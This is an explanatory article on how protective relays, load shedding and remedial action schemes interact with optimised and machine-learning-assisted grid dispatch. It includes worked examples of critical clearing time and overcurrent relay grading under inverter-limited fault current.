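# Protective Relays, Load Shedding and Remedial Action Schemes Under Automated Grid Dispatch

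## How protection works beneath the control centre

Power system protection is the automatic equipment that disconnects parts of an electricity grid when something in them fails. Its basic device is the protective relay, which measures current, voltage or frequency at one place and signals a circuit breaker, a heavy-duty switch, to open when the measurement meets a set condition. Other schemes protect the wider grid. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) cuts off blocks of customers in steps when the grid as a whole runs short of power. A remedial action scheme (RAS) trips or adjusts generators, customers or lines when it detects a condition that engineers identified in advance as dangerous.

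These all act without waiting for the control centre, where software sets how much each power plant should produce every few minutes, a process called dispatch. Dispatch still affects protection because it determines how much current each line carries and which generators are running when a failure occurs. Dispatch software is getting better at using the grid's spare capacity, and solar, wind and battery plants are replacing the spinning generators that engineers designed relays for. Both changes raise the question of whether defences built for the older grid still work.

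### Frequency, voltage and two kinds of generator

A grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so generators have to produce power at the moment customers use it. Grid frequency is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. A surplus of generation raises it and a shortage lowers it across the whole interconnected system. When a large generator fails in Kentucky, for example, frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff of FERC, the US federal energy regulator.

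Voltage is more local than frequency. Besides the real power that turns motors and heats kettles, alternating current carries reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines, transformers and motors. Reactive power does not travel far, so the grid needs sources of it close to the equipment that absorbs it. A shortage lowers voltage and, in the worst case, causes a runaway collapse. A surplus, common when lines are lightly loaded, raises voltage, and very high voltage can break down insulation. One region can therefore have a serious voltage problem while frequency looks normal everywhere.

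In a conventional power station, a synchronous generator turns in step with the grid's frequency. Its heavy rotor stores kinetic energy, and when demand suddenly exceeds supply, some of that energy flows into the grid and slows the fall in frequency. This effect, called inertia, needs no sensor or software. An inverter-based resource (a solar, wind or battery plant connected through power electronics) has no such rotor tied to the grid. It produces alternating current by fast switching, so its controls determine how it responds to a disturbance, within a current limit that protects the electronics. Most inverters are grid-following, meaning they track the grid's voltage and inject current in step with it, and they cannot run without that voltage. Grid-forming inverters set their own voltage and can run alone, but Slane and Mate (2026), in *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection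 of the Electrical Grid*, describe them as far less common and found mostly on small, self-contained grids.

### From a fault to an open breaker

A fault is a short circuit or other abnormal connection. Lightning, a branch or an animal can create a low-resistance path, which draws a large current and lowers the voltage nearby. The current can destroy equipment within seconds. The low voltage can do harm even sooner, because nearby generators can no longer export all their power, so they speed up. If the fault lasts longer than the critical clearing time, they lose synchronism with the rest of the grid.

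Current transformers and voltage transformers turn thousands of amperes and hundreds of thousands of volts into small proportional signals. A modern relay samples these signals many times per cycle, calculates their size and angle, and compares the results with thresholds that an engineer entered beforehand. If a threshold stays crossed for the set time delay, the relay closes a contact. Current from the station's battery then flows through the breaker's trip coil and releases a mechanism that pulls the breaker's contacts apart. An arc burns between them until the alternating current passes through zero and the breaker can stop the arc from striking again. The trip coil runs on a battery because a fault may cut off the station's ordinary supply when the breaker needs power.

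One cycle at 60 Hz lasts about 17 milliseconds, and a relay has a fraction of that time to distinguish a fault from a heavy but tolerable load, according to *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010). The breaker is slower. A remedial action scheme that responds to the relay's trip signal instead of waiting for the breaker to open gains one to five cycles, according to the *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, which oversees reliability in western North America. Schweitzer and colleagues used six cycles, a tenth of a second, as their limit for high-speed fault clearing.

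Many faults disappear once the line is dead, so relays often reclose the breaker after a short delay and lock it open only if the fault is still there. If a breaker fails to open, backup relays open the breakers around it, which takes longer and blacks out a larger part of the grid.

### The ladder of controls

The control centre works through its energy management system (EMS), the software that collects measurements, estimates the state of the grid and sends instructions. The EMS polls most data points only every two to six seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards. Operators use the EMS to keep the grid within the N-1 rule, which requires it to survive any single credible contingency, meaning the loss of a line, generator or other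 equipment. FERC notes that operators have at most 30 minutes after such a loss to return the grid to a state that could survive the next one.

The N-1 rule depends on protection working correctly. When relays clear a line fault as intended, the grid loses only that line, but if a breaker sticks or a relay on a healthy neighbouring line also trips, the grid loses more than the N-1 calculation allowed for. Operators in most areas guard against some double losses, such as two lines on the same towers, but they cannot guard against every pair.

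| Control | Time to act | What it measures | Control centre's part at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay and breaker | About a tenth of a second for a high-speed trip | Local current and voltage, sometimes with a signal from the line's far end | None |
| RAS | A few cycles to under 1 second for stability; several seconds for slow voltage collapse; minutes for overloads | Breaker positions, line flows and other signals, often from several stations | Usually none, though it often arms the scheme beforehand |
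| UFLS | Fractions of a second to seconds after frequency reaches a set level | Local frequency | None |
| Generator governor | Milliseconds to seconds | Shaft speed or local frequency | None |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Frequency and flows to neighbouring areas | Calculates and sends the signals |
| Dispatch | Every few minutes | Estimated state of the grid and expected demand | Makes the choice |

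When the grid loses a large generator, several of these controls act in sequence. Inertia immediately slows the fall in frequency. Governors then raise the output of the remaining machines by an amount that depends on a setting called droop. With the typical 5% droop, a 1% change in frequency changes a plant's output by 20% of its rating, according to ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of training slides for grid engineers. A battery or other inverter plant with power to spare can respond fully in about 30 cycles, or half a second. In a western North American event plotted by NERC, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the generator failed. If it had fallen to the first UFLS level, relays would have begun disconnecting customers.

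Governors stop the fall, but they do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. That is the job of automatic generation control, which runs in the EMS of each balancing authority, the organisation responsible for matching supply and demand in one area. The software calculates an area control error, which, without small correction terms, is

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency).

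B is the area's obligation to support frequency, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. In NERC's example, an area with B = −50 is buying 300 MW but drawing 310 MW while frequency is 60.01 Hz. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high. This calculation needs metered flows from every connection to a neighbour, so it belongs in a control centre. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) likewise distinguishes the immediate response, which comes from local devices, from the later correction, which comes from manual or automated dispatch through a central system.

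WECC rules out using the EMS for stability problems because it responds too slowly. With scans every two to four seconds, a round trip from measurement to action takes at least four seconds, and a sensible design allows three to five scan times. A high-speed relay and its breaker can clear a fault in about a tenth of a second. WECC would consider an EMS-based RAS only for problems that can wait six to ten seconds or longer. Control-centre software also fails from time to time. NERC analysed 521 EMS events that companies had reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019.

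### Dependability and security

Protection can fail to operate when required, which is a lapse in dependability, or operate when not required, which is a lapse in security. Engineers call either failure a misoperation. The relay manufacturer SEL (2007) states that no design can maximise both dependability and security.

The simplest case is the current threshold at which a relay trips. Lowering it catches weaker faults but also trips the line on heavy loads that it could have carried. Communication between relays involves the same choice. Relays at the two ends of a line often exchange signals, because a relay at one end has trouble telling a fault just inside the far end from one just beyond it. In a permissive scheme, the relay trips quickly for such a fault only if the far end sends a permission signal. In a blocking scheme, it trips unless the far end sends a blocking signal. If the channel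 fails, the permissive scheme may not clear a real fault quickly, while the blocking scheme may trip for a fault on another line.

Schweitzer and colleagues, who work for SEL, put numbers on these choices by adding up the ways in which each component could fail. Converted into hours and years, their estimates for one line with ordinary commissioning tests are:

| Scheme | Hours a year when it could not clear a fault at high speed | Average years between false trips |
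|---|---|---|
| Single permissive scheme | 22 | 43 |
| Single blocking scheme | 19 | 21 |
| Two permissive schemes, either of which can trip | 1.5 | 37 |
| Three permissive schemes, two of which must agree | 1.4 | about 1,090 |
| The same, but two of the three share a battery supply, a channel and instrument transformers | 13 | 98 |

Adding a second scheme in parallel makes a missed fault about fifteen times less likely but a false trip about 16% more likely, since either device can now trip the line by mistake. In theory, voting among three schemes avoids this trade-off, but it costs about $50,000 in relays, engineering and wiring, against $21,000 for a single scheme, and much of the gain is lost if the three share parts. The ratios are more reliable than the absolute figures because some of the model's failure rates are assumed, including the rate of settings errors.

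Whether a false trip or a failure to trip is worse depends on the state of the grid. When there is plenty of margin, a false trip removes one line, which the N-1 rule already allows for, so it makes sense to favour dependability. On a heavily loaded grid, or one that has just lost another element, the same false trip can start a cascade. WECC names unwanted relay operations as an important historical cause of major disturbances. They are also more common than failures to trip. Schweitzer and colleagues cite one utility's records of more than 1,400 relay operations over 18 months, in which 79 were misoperations and false trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one.

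### Four kinds of independence

Engineers often call relays and load shedding autonomous. The word covers several properties, and a device can have some of them without the others.

Independent measurement means the device takes its own readings. A UFLS relay does this when it measures frequency at its own substation. A RAS that relies on EMS data for arming (being made ready, with the amount to trip already chosen) does so only in part. WECC warns that a scheme run through the EMS may need a second scheme outside the EMS in case the data stop updating, as happened in the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

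Independent logic means that the decision runs in equipment that does nothing else of importance. One digital device can now hold both line protection and RAS functions. WECC allows this but considers separate devices more secure. In a shared device, a routine test or software change on one function may disable the other. Some owners of large schemes go further and install two complete sets of three controllers, where each set acts when at least two of its controllers agree.

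Protection schemes differ in how much they depend on communication. A relay can trip at once, without a communication channel, for faults well inside its own line. Schweitzer and colleagues assumed that the relays at both ends would detect about 45% of line faults without the channel, and that high-speed clearing of the other 55% would need it. Most RAS depend on fast links throughout, because they detect a problem at one site, process the data at another and act at a third.

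Settings are the hardest to make independent, because people choose them in advance from studies of how the grid will behave. Many organisations are involved. FERC counts roughly 101 balancing authorities, 174 transmission operators and 1,054 generation entities in the United States, and the owners of lines and power plants generally set their own relays. Duplicating the hardware gives little protection against a shared error. Schweitzer and colleagues modelled two parallel schemes and found that adding settings and design mistakes common to both raised the time without high-speed protection from 1.5 hours a year to about 10. Thorough testing and review reduced it to a little over 2 in the model. In the utility records they cite, settings mistakes and other human errors caused 45% of the misoperations, while relay failures caused 4.5%.

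A review can catch a wrong number, but it is less likely to catch one that was right when the grid ran differently. To set a line relay, an engineer has to assume the largest load current the line will carry and the smallest fault current the relay must detect. Dispatch affects both because it determines how much power flows down the line and which generators are connected to feed a fault.

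## Automated dispatch and the margin it leaves for relays

Dispatch software makes those choices by solving an optimisation problem, optimal power flow. In its simplest form, the software looks for the generator outputs P₁, P₂ and so on that minimise the cost of an hour's generation,

c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + …

where c is each generator's cost per megawatt-hour (MWh). The answer has to meet three conditions:

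- total generation equals total demand;
- each generator stays between its minimum and maximum output;
- the flow on each line, in either direction, stays within the line's limit.

The alternating voltage at the sending end of a line peaks slightly earlier than the voltage at the receiving end, and this lead, the voltage angle, makes power flow along the line. DC optimal power flow, a quick version of the dispatch problem, treats the flow as proportional to the angle and ignores reactive power, voltage limits and losses. (The name is historical, and the grid still carries alternating current.) The AC version includes them, but its equations are much harder to solve. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *ML-OPF-Bench* that operators often have to fall back on the DC version because the AC version takes too long to solve.

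### Why the cheapest dispatch often sits on a limit

Suppose a group of power stations can supply 1,500 MW at $20 per MWh and export it to a city over a corridor of lines with a limit of 1,000 MW. The city needs 2,000 MW and has its own plants, which cost $50 per MWh. The cheapest dispatch imports exactly 1,000 MW and generates the rest in the city, for $70,000 an hour. Leaving 100 MW of the corridor unused would add $3,000 an hour, so a solver that minimises cost will use the full 1,000 MW unless someone lowers the limit to include a margin.

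When costs are linear, as here, there is always a cheapest dispatch at a corner of the permitted region, where several limits are met exactly. Real cost curves bend upwards, which sometimes leaves slack. If the exporting stations' next megawatt already cost $50 when they reached 800 MW, the solver would stop there and leave 200 MW of the corridor free. But where there is plenty of cheap power on one side of a bottleneck, as there often is with wind and solar, the line limit binds first. Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, train models to imitate the AC calculation, selecting the training cases by which limits bind. Their models generalise better than models trained on the same number of cases sampled in other ways.

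A line can be at its limit in this calculation while carrying well below its capacity, because operators apply the N-1 rule by restricting what each line would carry after the loss of another. If the corridor has two equal lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, a limit of 1,000 MW on the pair leaves both half loaded, and either could take over the whole flow if the other tripped. The optimiser preserves this reserve because it is part of the limit, but removes any additional slack that a cautious forecast or a hurried operator might have left by accident.

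None of this depends on machine learning, since any correct solver finds the same corner. It matters more for protection that both versions of the problem describe a steady state, with no term for generator inertia or fault duration.

### Learned solvers

Machine learning is used in the dispatch calculation mainly to save time. A neural network trained on thousands of solved cases can go from demand to dispatch in one step, while an ordinary solver has to iterate. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard solver took 24 seconds to find the AC optimum for a test grid called Texas2k at nominal load, but 83 seconds after load rose by less than 10%.

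GridSFM is a neural network with 15 million parameters, small by current standards, that Bhan and colleagues trained on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. Its cost error was 2.45% on conditions held back from training. A conventional solver needed about 7.5 times fewer iterations on Texas2k when it started from GridSFM's answer. On grids of 10,000 buses, with an added step that moves the answer back inside the limits, the method produced valid dispatches with a cost gap of 0.57%.

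Liu and colleagues tested learned methods on standard grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses and measured cost and limit violations separately. On the 300-bus grid with the DC equations, plain linear regression gave a dispatch 0.003% cheaper than the true optimum, which is possible only if the dispatch breaks a limit. On the 118-bus grid, the top-ranked method for the AC equations was an ordinary neural network with a prediction error of 0.3%, which rose to 87% under heavy, congested load. Methods that stayed within limits in those conditions did so mainly by correcting the prediction afterward, which took extra computing time. More training data improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce violations, and larger networks did not consistently do better.

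Part of the difficulty is that the set of permitted AC dispatches can split into separate pieces, as Bhan and colleagues point out. A neural network's output varies continuously with its input, so it cannot jump from one piece to another when the optimum does. GridSFM's training avoids this problem by penalizing limit violations instead of forbidding them, and leaves their repair to a later step.

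A learned solver with a reliable correction step therefore leaves about as much margin as a conventional one. Without that step, a learned solver is most likely to overload lines during congested hours, when margins are smallest.

### What machine learning does in control rooms

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in dispatch. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such tools at the Texas grid operator, which serves more than 27 million customers. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The tools only advise staff, who read the results on an internal web platform, but they can still affect loading indirectly because operators who trust a forecast have less reason to hold capacity back for surprises.

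ERCOT is also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most of the anomalies ERCOT had analysed came from wrong data fed into its dispatch software, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months. With wrong data, any solution method can produce a dispatch that is optimal for a grid that differs from the real one.

Fast approximations of optimal power flow have made less progress in operations. ERCOT lists them only as a potential use. Its existing calculation, which allows for contingencies, is so slow that staff have to limit the scope of real-time studies, and a learned model might let them run more. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body that works with utilities, has run a public competition for learned models that decide which power stations to start, using data from the Irish grid. Neither example involves a learned solver setting the dispatch of a large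 grid.

Some tools advise operators on switching. Instead of changing what generators produce, an operator can change how lines connect inside a substation, which redirects power at almost no cost. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a system that does this for TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, on a part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. On the evening before each day, the tool:

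1. calculates DC flows for every relevant arrangement of the substations, both with the grid intact and after each single outage;
2. discards arrangements that would overload something and favours those that stay valid for many hours;
3. builds schedules for the day that trade lower flows against less switching;
4. picks 20 to 30 varied schedules and checks them with TenneT's own AC software.

The operator then chooses one or none. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes this as full human control. It counts GridOptions among the first tools of its kind in a control room and calls the field "still in its infancy".

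Researchers have also trained agents to do such switching by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Most of that work runs in simulation. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses a common simulator, Grid2Op, in which each line has a loading ratio. A ratio near one means the line is close to its thermal limit, and a persistent overload may disconnect it.

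The clearest case of such an agent acting on a real grid is in Xinchang County, eastern China. State Grid Zhejiang is testing a reinforcement-learning agent on the county's distribution grid, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the network. The agent ended the reverse flow by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing how five lines were operating, two at 35 kV and three at 10 kV. This is a local grid, with much lower voltages than the transmission lines that most of this subject concerns.

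Switzerland has gone furthest towards automatic action at national level. Swissgrid (2026), the country's transmission operator, describes an "Optimizer Autopilot" that predicts imbalances between supply and demand, selects the cheapest offers of balancing energy and activates them without waiting for a person. It went into live operation between January and May 2025. An earlier version only made recommendations, and control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help use it until the automatic version was ready. Operators now review the autopilot's results regularly. Its job is narrower than dispatching every power station, since it handles only balancing energy.

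Language models mostly read, explain and run studies, and the systems described here are advisory for now. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has demonstrated one tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms and another that sets up grid simulations after an engineer approves the scope of work. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, have built an agent that supports control-room decisions with a simulated copy of the grid. *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), funded by Guangdong Power Grid, proposes a design that includes an action module, but the paper is a framework and a survey of possible uses.

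Large American operators do not seem in a hurry to change that. Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities.

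### Is there evidence of higher loading?

Little measured evidence shows that any of these tools makes lines run closer to their limits. Swissgrid describes lower costs and less routine work but gives no line loadings. Xinhua reports that local use of renewable energy in Xinchang rose by about 32% year on year, but it also gives no loadings, and a year-on-year change also reflects new solar panels and different weather.

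Viebahn and colleagues report that GridOptions produces significantly better schedules than those the operators already knew. Part of the improvement is lower flow on the most heavily loaded lines, which immediately increases the margin. But TenneT also wants the tool to free capacity for maintenance and new customers, and if new solar parks take up that capacity, the margin will disappear again. Before the software was introduced, solar parks in this part of the Netherlands had already pushed operators closer to the grid's limits, and in a growing number of regions customers could not get a new or larger connection.

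The most direct way to allow higher loading is to let a line's rating follow the weather, which needs no machine learning. A line's thermal limit is the current that heats its conductor to the highest safe temperature, and that current depends on the weather. At a steady temperature, the heat from the current (I²R, where I is current and R is resistance) equals the net cooling from wind and radiation. If the net cooling doubles, the permitted current rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. A fixed rating has to assume something close to a hot, still day, so a rating that follows the weather allows more current on most other days.

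On a cool, windy afternoon, such a rating could raise the limit of the corridor in the example from 1,000 MW to about 1,400 MW. The solver would use the whole increase at once because each extra megawatt saves $30 an hour, or about $12,000 an hour in total. Wind cools the conductors but doesn't help keep generators in step, so the corridor may now be limited by stability rather than conductor temperature.

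### How loading shortens the time to clear a fault

Suppose lightning causes a severe fault on a short local line beside the exporting power stations. During the fault, the stations cannot export power, but their turbines keep supplying the same mechanical power, so the rotors move further ahead of the city's grid. When the relays disconnect the local line, the stations can export again over the corridor, which is still intact. Because their rotor angle is now larger, they export more power than the turbines supply, and this slows the rotors. If the fault lasts longer than the critical clearing time, the rotors swing too far ahead for the corridor to keep them synchronized with the city's grid.

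The equal-area criterion gives that time. The power that the corridor carries depends on the angle δ between the stations and the city:

export = Pmax sin δ

Let Pmax be 2,000 MW both before and after the fault. Engineers usually write such quantities "per unit", as multiples of a chosen base. With a base of 1,000 MW, Pmax is 2.0 and the original export is 1.0. The rotors' motion follows the swing equation,

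(2H/ω) × (acceleration of δ) = Pm − Pe

where Pm is the mechanical power from the turbines and Pe is the electrical power leaving the stations. H is the inertia constant, the kinetic energy in the rotors divided by the base power. Here it is 4 seconds, which means 4,000 megajoules. For a 60 Hz grid, ω is 2π × 60, or 377 radians per second.

Multiplying both sides by the rate of change of δ and integrating turns this into an energy equation. On a graph of power against angle, the area between Pm and Pe during the fault represents the energy the rotors gain, and the area between Pe and Pm after clearing represents the energy they can give back. The stations stay in step if the second area can be at least as large as the first.

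The rotors start at an angle δ₀, where Pmax sin δ₀ = Pm. If the relays clear the fault at an angle δc, then

energy gained = Pm(δc − δ₀)

The corridor can slow the rotors only until δ reaches π − δ₀. Beyond that angle it carries less than the turbines supply. So

energy the rotors can give back = Pmax(cos δc + cos δ₀) − Pm(π − δ₀ − δc)

Setting the two equal gives the critical angle:

cos δc = (Pm/Pmax)(π − 2δ₀) − cos δ₀

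During the fault Pe is zero, so the acceleration is constant, and the time to reach δc is

critical clearing time = √[4H(δc − δ₀) / (ωPm)]

At an export of 1.0, δ₀ is 30° (0.524 radians) and cos δc is 0.5 × 2.094 − 0.866 = 0.181, so δc is 79.6° (1.389 radians). The critical clearing time is √(16 × 0.865 / 377), or 0.19 seconds. Repeating the calculation at higher exports gives:

| Export (MW) | Starting angle | Critical angle | Critical clearing time | In cycles at 60 Hz |
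|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30° | 80° | 0.19 s | 11.5 |
| 1,200 | 37° | 72° | 0.15 s | 8.8 |
| 1,400 | 44° | 66° | 0.11 s | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 53° | 65° | 0.07 s | 4.4 |

Raising the export by 40% cuts the time by 44%, because the rotors accelerate 40% faster and the angle they can safely gain shrinks from 50° to 22°.

Schweitzer and colleagues put the limit for high-speed fault clearing at six cycles. With an export of 1,000 MW, a fault cleared in six cycles leaves more than five cycles to spare. At 1,400 MW, it leaves half a cycle, about 8 milliseconds. The stations survive in both cases, and control room operators would see no difference until something went slightly wrong.

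A stuck breaker is one way for that to happen. Backup relays have to wait until the first breaker should have opened, plus a safety margin, before they act. WECC puts the time between a relay's trip signal and an open breaker at one to five cycles. An illustrative fast sequence might take one cycle for the relay, two for the first breaker, three for the safety margin and two for the neighbouring breakers, a total of eight cycles, or 0.13 seconds. That is fast enough at 1,000 or 1,200 MW but too slow at 1,400 MW. With five-cycle breakers and the same margin, the total is 14 cycles, which is too slow even at 1,000 MW.

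These figures come from a simplified model that treats all the stations as one machine, leaves out their voltage controls and assumes a very severe fault. Most faults involve only one of the three phases, so some power still gets through and the relays have longer to act. But a fault on the corridor itself would take out one of its lines and lower Pmax afterwards, which shortens the time. The model also assumes that the same machines stay on line as their output rises. If the dispatch started extra machines to supply the additional 400 MW, their rotors would add inertia. Actual limits come from detailed simulation, though the direction of the effect is the same.

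### Studied and unstudied operating points

Relay-setting studies typically cover a limited set of cases, such as the summer peak, a night of light load and the outage of a large power station. Engineers choose settings that work in all of them with some margin. They use the same kind of study to determine the clearing times the grid needs. This approach is reasonable when the real grid stays within or close to the range of these cases.

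Even without a software error or an attacker, an optimiser can select any combination of outputs that satisfies its limits, including ones that no protection engineer has examined. Bhan and colleagues write that renewables and large new loads can also push the grid to operating points that operators have not seen before. Where the set of permitted dispatches is split into separate regions, a small change in demand can greatly change the cheapest dispatch. A study of two afternoons with similar demand might therefore miss a very different dispatch at a demand level between them.

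Switching makes the problem larger. GridOptions is designed to find useful arrangements that operators have not tried, with at most three busbar couplers open at once. A coupler joins two sections of a substation. If each of the nine substations has one coupler, there are 130 ways to open three or fewer, before counting the ways to divide the lines between the sections. Opening a coupler can remove a path for fault current, so a relay may measure less current during a fault than it was set for. It can also weaken the connection between distant generators and the rest of the grid, which lowers Pmax and shortens the critical clearing time.

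Viebahn and colleagues list the tool's objectives and constraints, which cover flows with the grid intact, flows after an outage, and the amount of switching, but not fault current, relay settings or stability. Omitting these is reasonable for a first version that leaves the decision to an operator, provided the operator or someone else checks them. The omission would be much harder to justify if the tool acted by itself.

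How often a grid operates outside its studied range has to be measured, but developers of dispatch tools mostly measure other things, such as cost and computing time. Many unstudied operating points are harmless, because relay settings include margins and a dispatch that differs from every studied case may still produce currents well within the range of those cases. The danger is greatest when an unfamiliar dispatch pattern coincides with a tight limit, and optimisation makes this more likely because its solutions tend to lie at limits.

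### Putting stability into the dispatch

The usual remedy is to give the solver a limit that already allows for stability. Engineers simulate faults in advance, find the largest transfer that the grid can survive, and enter it as a cap. In the example, clearing within six cycles allows an export of about 1,440 MW, so the thermal limit of 1,400 MW binds first. If the stations also have to survive a stuck breaker with the eight-cycle sequence, the cap falls to about 1,270 MW, which costs $3,900 an hour more than exporting 1,400 MW. A remedial action scheme can raise such a cap by tripping some of the exporting generators straight after a fault, but the grid then relies on one more automatic system.

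A fixed cap is simple and fast, and the DC version of the problem can include it, but it is valid only under the conditions used to calculate it. The critical clearing time is proportional to the square root of the inertia constant, H. If half the rotating machines shut down and inverters replace their output without adding inertia, the simple model gives 0.076 seconds at 1,400 MW, or 4.6 cycles. High-speed relays that take six cycles would be too slow. This is only a rough guide, because inverters change more than inertia. Since dispatch also affects which machines are running, a cap on power alone can be too loose in some hours and stricter than necessary in others.

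The usual form of the AC problem, as Liu and colleagues write it, includes a rough substitute, which is a cap on the voltage angle across each line. In the example, a cap of about 39° between the stations and the city would have the same effect as the 1,270 MW limit. But the cap does not depend on inertia or clearing time, so it would stay at 39° even after half the machines had gone.

A more flexible approach is to check each dispatch before using it. Software simulates a list of faults at the proposed outputs and, if one of them would make generators lose step, tightens the limit and solves again. The simulation step is called dynamic security assessment. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists it among five leading uses of machine learning in grid operation in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. Finishing the check in time is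 difficult because each simulation follows the grid through several seconds in small steps, the list of faults can be long, and dispatch repeats every few minutes. ERCOT's difficulty in running its existing steady-state studies in real time suggests how hard the dynamic ones would be.

The third option is to write stability into the optimisation itself, for instance as

critical clearing time ≥ actual clearing time + margin

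This lets the solver find the cheapest way to stay stable, perhaps by running an extra machine for its inertia instead of cutting exports. However, the condition is highly nonlinear, and nobody can write it as neatly for a real grid as for one group of generators. A trained model can replace the simulations, but an optimiser pushes its answer towards the limit of what the model accepts as stable. If that limit is slightly too loose somewhere, the cheapest dispatch is likely to be there. A model with good average accuracy can therefore perform worse inside an optimiser than it did in testing. As with learned solvers, the safeguard is to simulate the final dispatch properly before sending it out.

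All three methods generally leave out any check that the relays will operate as expected. A simulation with fault clearing set at six cycles will still show the dispatch as stable even if the dispatched generators supply too little fault current for the relay to trip that quickly. Catching this problem requires testing the relay settings against the new operating point as well. EPRI is experimenting with a language-model agent that runs short-circuit and wide-area protection studies, checks whether relays trip in the right order and updates settings. A companion agent for studying whether generators stay in step is only planned.

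Such an agent seems most useful for widening the range of studied cases, which it could do with little extra work. Changing the settings every time the dispatch changes would be riskier, because setting errors are already a known cause of misoperations, and each automatic change could introduce a wrong setting with less time for anyone to review it. It is safer to test the existing settings against many more dispatches and to forbid any dispatch for which they fail until an engineer has looked at the relay.

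## Overcurrent relays and the limited fault current of inverters

The simplest relay setting to test against a new dispatch is a current threshold. An overcurrent relay trips its breaker when the current exceeds a set value, called the pickup. According to Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, the pickup should lie between the largest load current and the smallest fault current. Near spinning generators, the gap between the two is wide because a short circuit draws several times the normal current. An inverter may supply barely more than its normal current during a fault, so the gap can disappear.

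On transmission lines, overcurrent relays mostly serve as backup or detect ground faults. They are often the main protection on the lower-voltage networks that supply streets and factories.

### Pickup, time and direction

An instantaneous overcurrent element trips without deliberate delay. To stop it tripping for faults on the next line, engineers set its pickup above the current that a fault at the far end of its own line would draw. It therefore covers only the nearer part of the line, and how much depends on the strength of the source. In one of Schneider Electric's examples, a fault at the far end of an 11 kV cable draws 8,800 A. If the source weakens by about half, even a fault right beside the relay draws only 6,800 A, so a relay set at 8,800 A protects none of the cable. Source strength matters less on circuits with more impedance. When a transformer separates two relays, it limits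 the current much more than the source does, and one setting can work for both the strong and the weak source.

An inverse-time element waits before it trips, and waits longer when the current is smaller. The standard inverse curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

where t is the operating time in seconds, I is the measured current and Is is the pickup. TMS, the time multiplier setting, stretches or shrinks the whole curve. With a TMS of 0.1, the relay trips after about 0.30 seconds at ten times pickup, 1.0 second at twice pickup and 3.8 seconds at 1.2 times pickup. Below pickup it never trips.

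With a steeper curve, a relay's operating time changes more as the current changes. With the same TMS, the IEC's "extremely inverse" curve gives 0.08 seconds at ten times pickup but 2.7 seconds at twice pickup. Engineers like such curves because they match the way fuses melt, but a weaker source delays relays with these curves more than those with flatter ones.

The size of a current does not show the direction of the fault. If two parallel lines feed a substation, a fault on one also draws current through the other, and non-directional relays may disconnect both. A directional element compares the angle of the current with the angle of the voltage, so that the relay trips only for faults on one side.

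### Relays in series

When several relays carry the same fault current, the one nearest the fault should trip first, so engineers give each relay further back a longer delay. The difference between successive delays, called the grading margin, covers the time the first breaker needs to interrupt the current, plus timing errors and a safety allowance. Schneider Electric recommends about 0.3 seconds for digital relays and 0.4 for electromechanical ones.

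Suppose a power plant feeds a line with two relays on it. The feeder relay, further from the plant, has a pickup of 400 A and a TMS of 0.1. The backup relay, nearer the plant, has a pickup of 500 A and a TMS of 0.18. If a fault beyond both relays draws 4,000 A, the feeder relay trips after 0.30 seconds. The backup relay would trip after 0.59 seconds, which leaves the recommended margin.

If the same fault draws only 800 A, the feeder relay takes 1.0 second to trip and the backup 2.7 seconds. At 480 A the feeder relay still trips, after 3.8 seconds, but the current is below the backup relay's pickup, so nothing will clear the fault if the feeder breaker sticks. The feeder relay still trips first in both cases, so a check of the trip order alone would miss the slower clearing and the loss of backup.

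### Why inverters hold their current down

A synchronous generator contains tonnes of copper and iron, which can absorb the heat of a large current for a few seconds. An inverter's transistors are small and overheat much faster, so its controls measure the current continuously and cap it. A manufacturer could fit larger transistors, but the extra capacity would go mostly unused. Kasztenny, Fischer and Hooshyar (2026), in *From Complexity to Consistency*, expect cost pressure to keep manufacturers sizing transistors for load rather than for faults. They put the present limit at about 1.2 to 1.5 times rated current and say it could perhaps reach 2 times in future.

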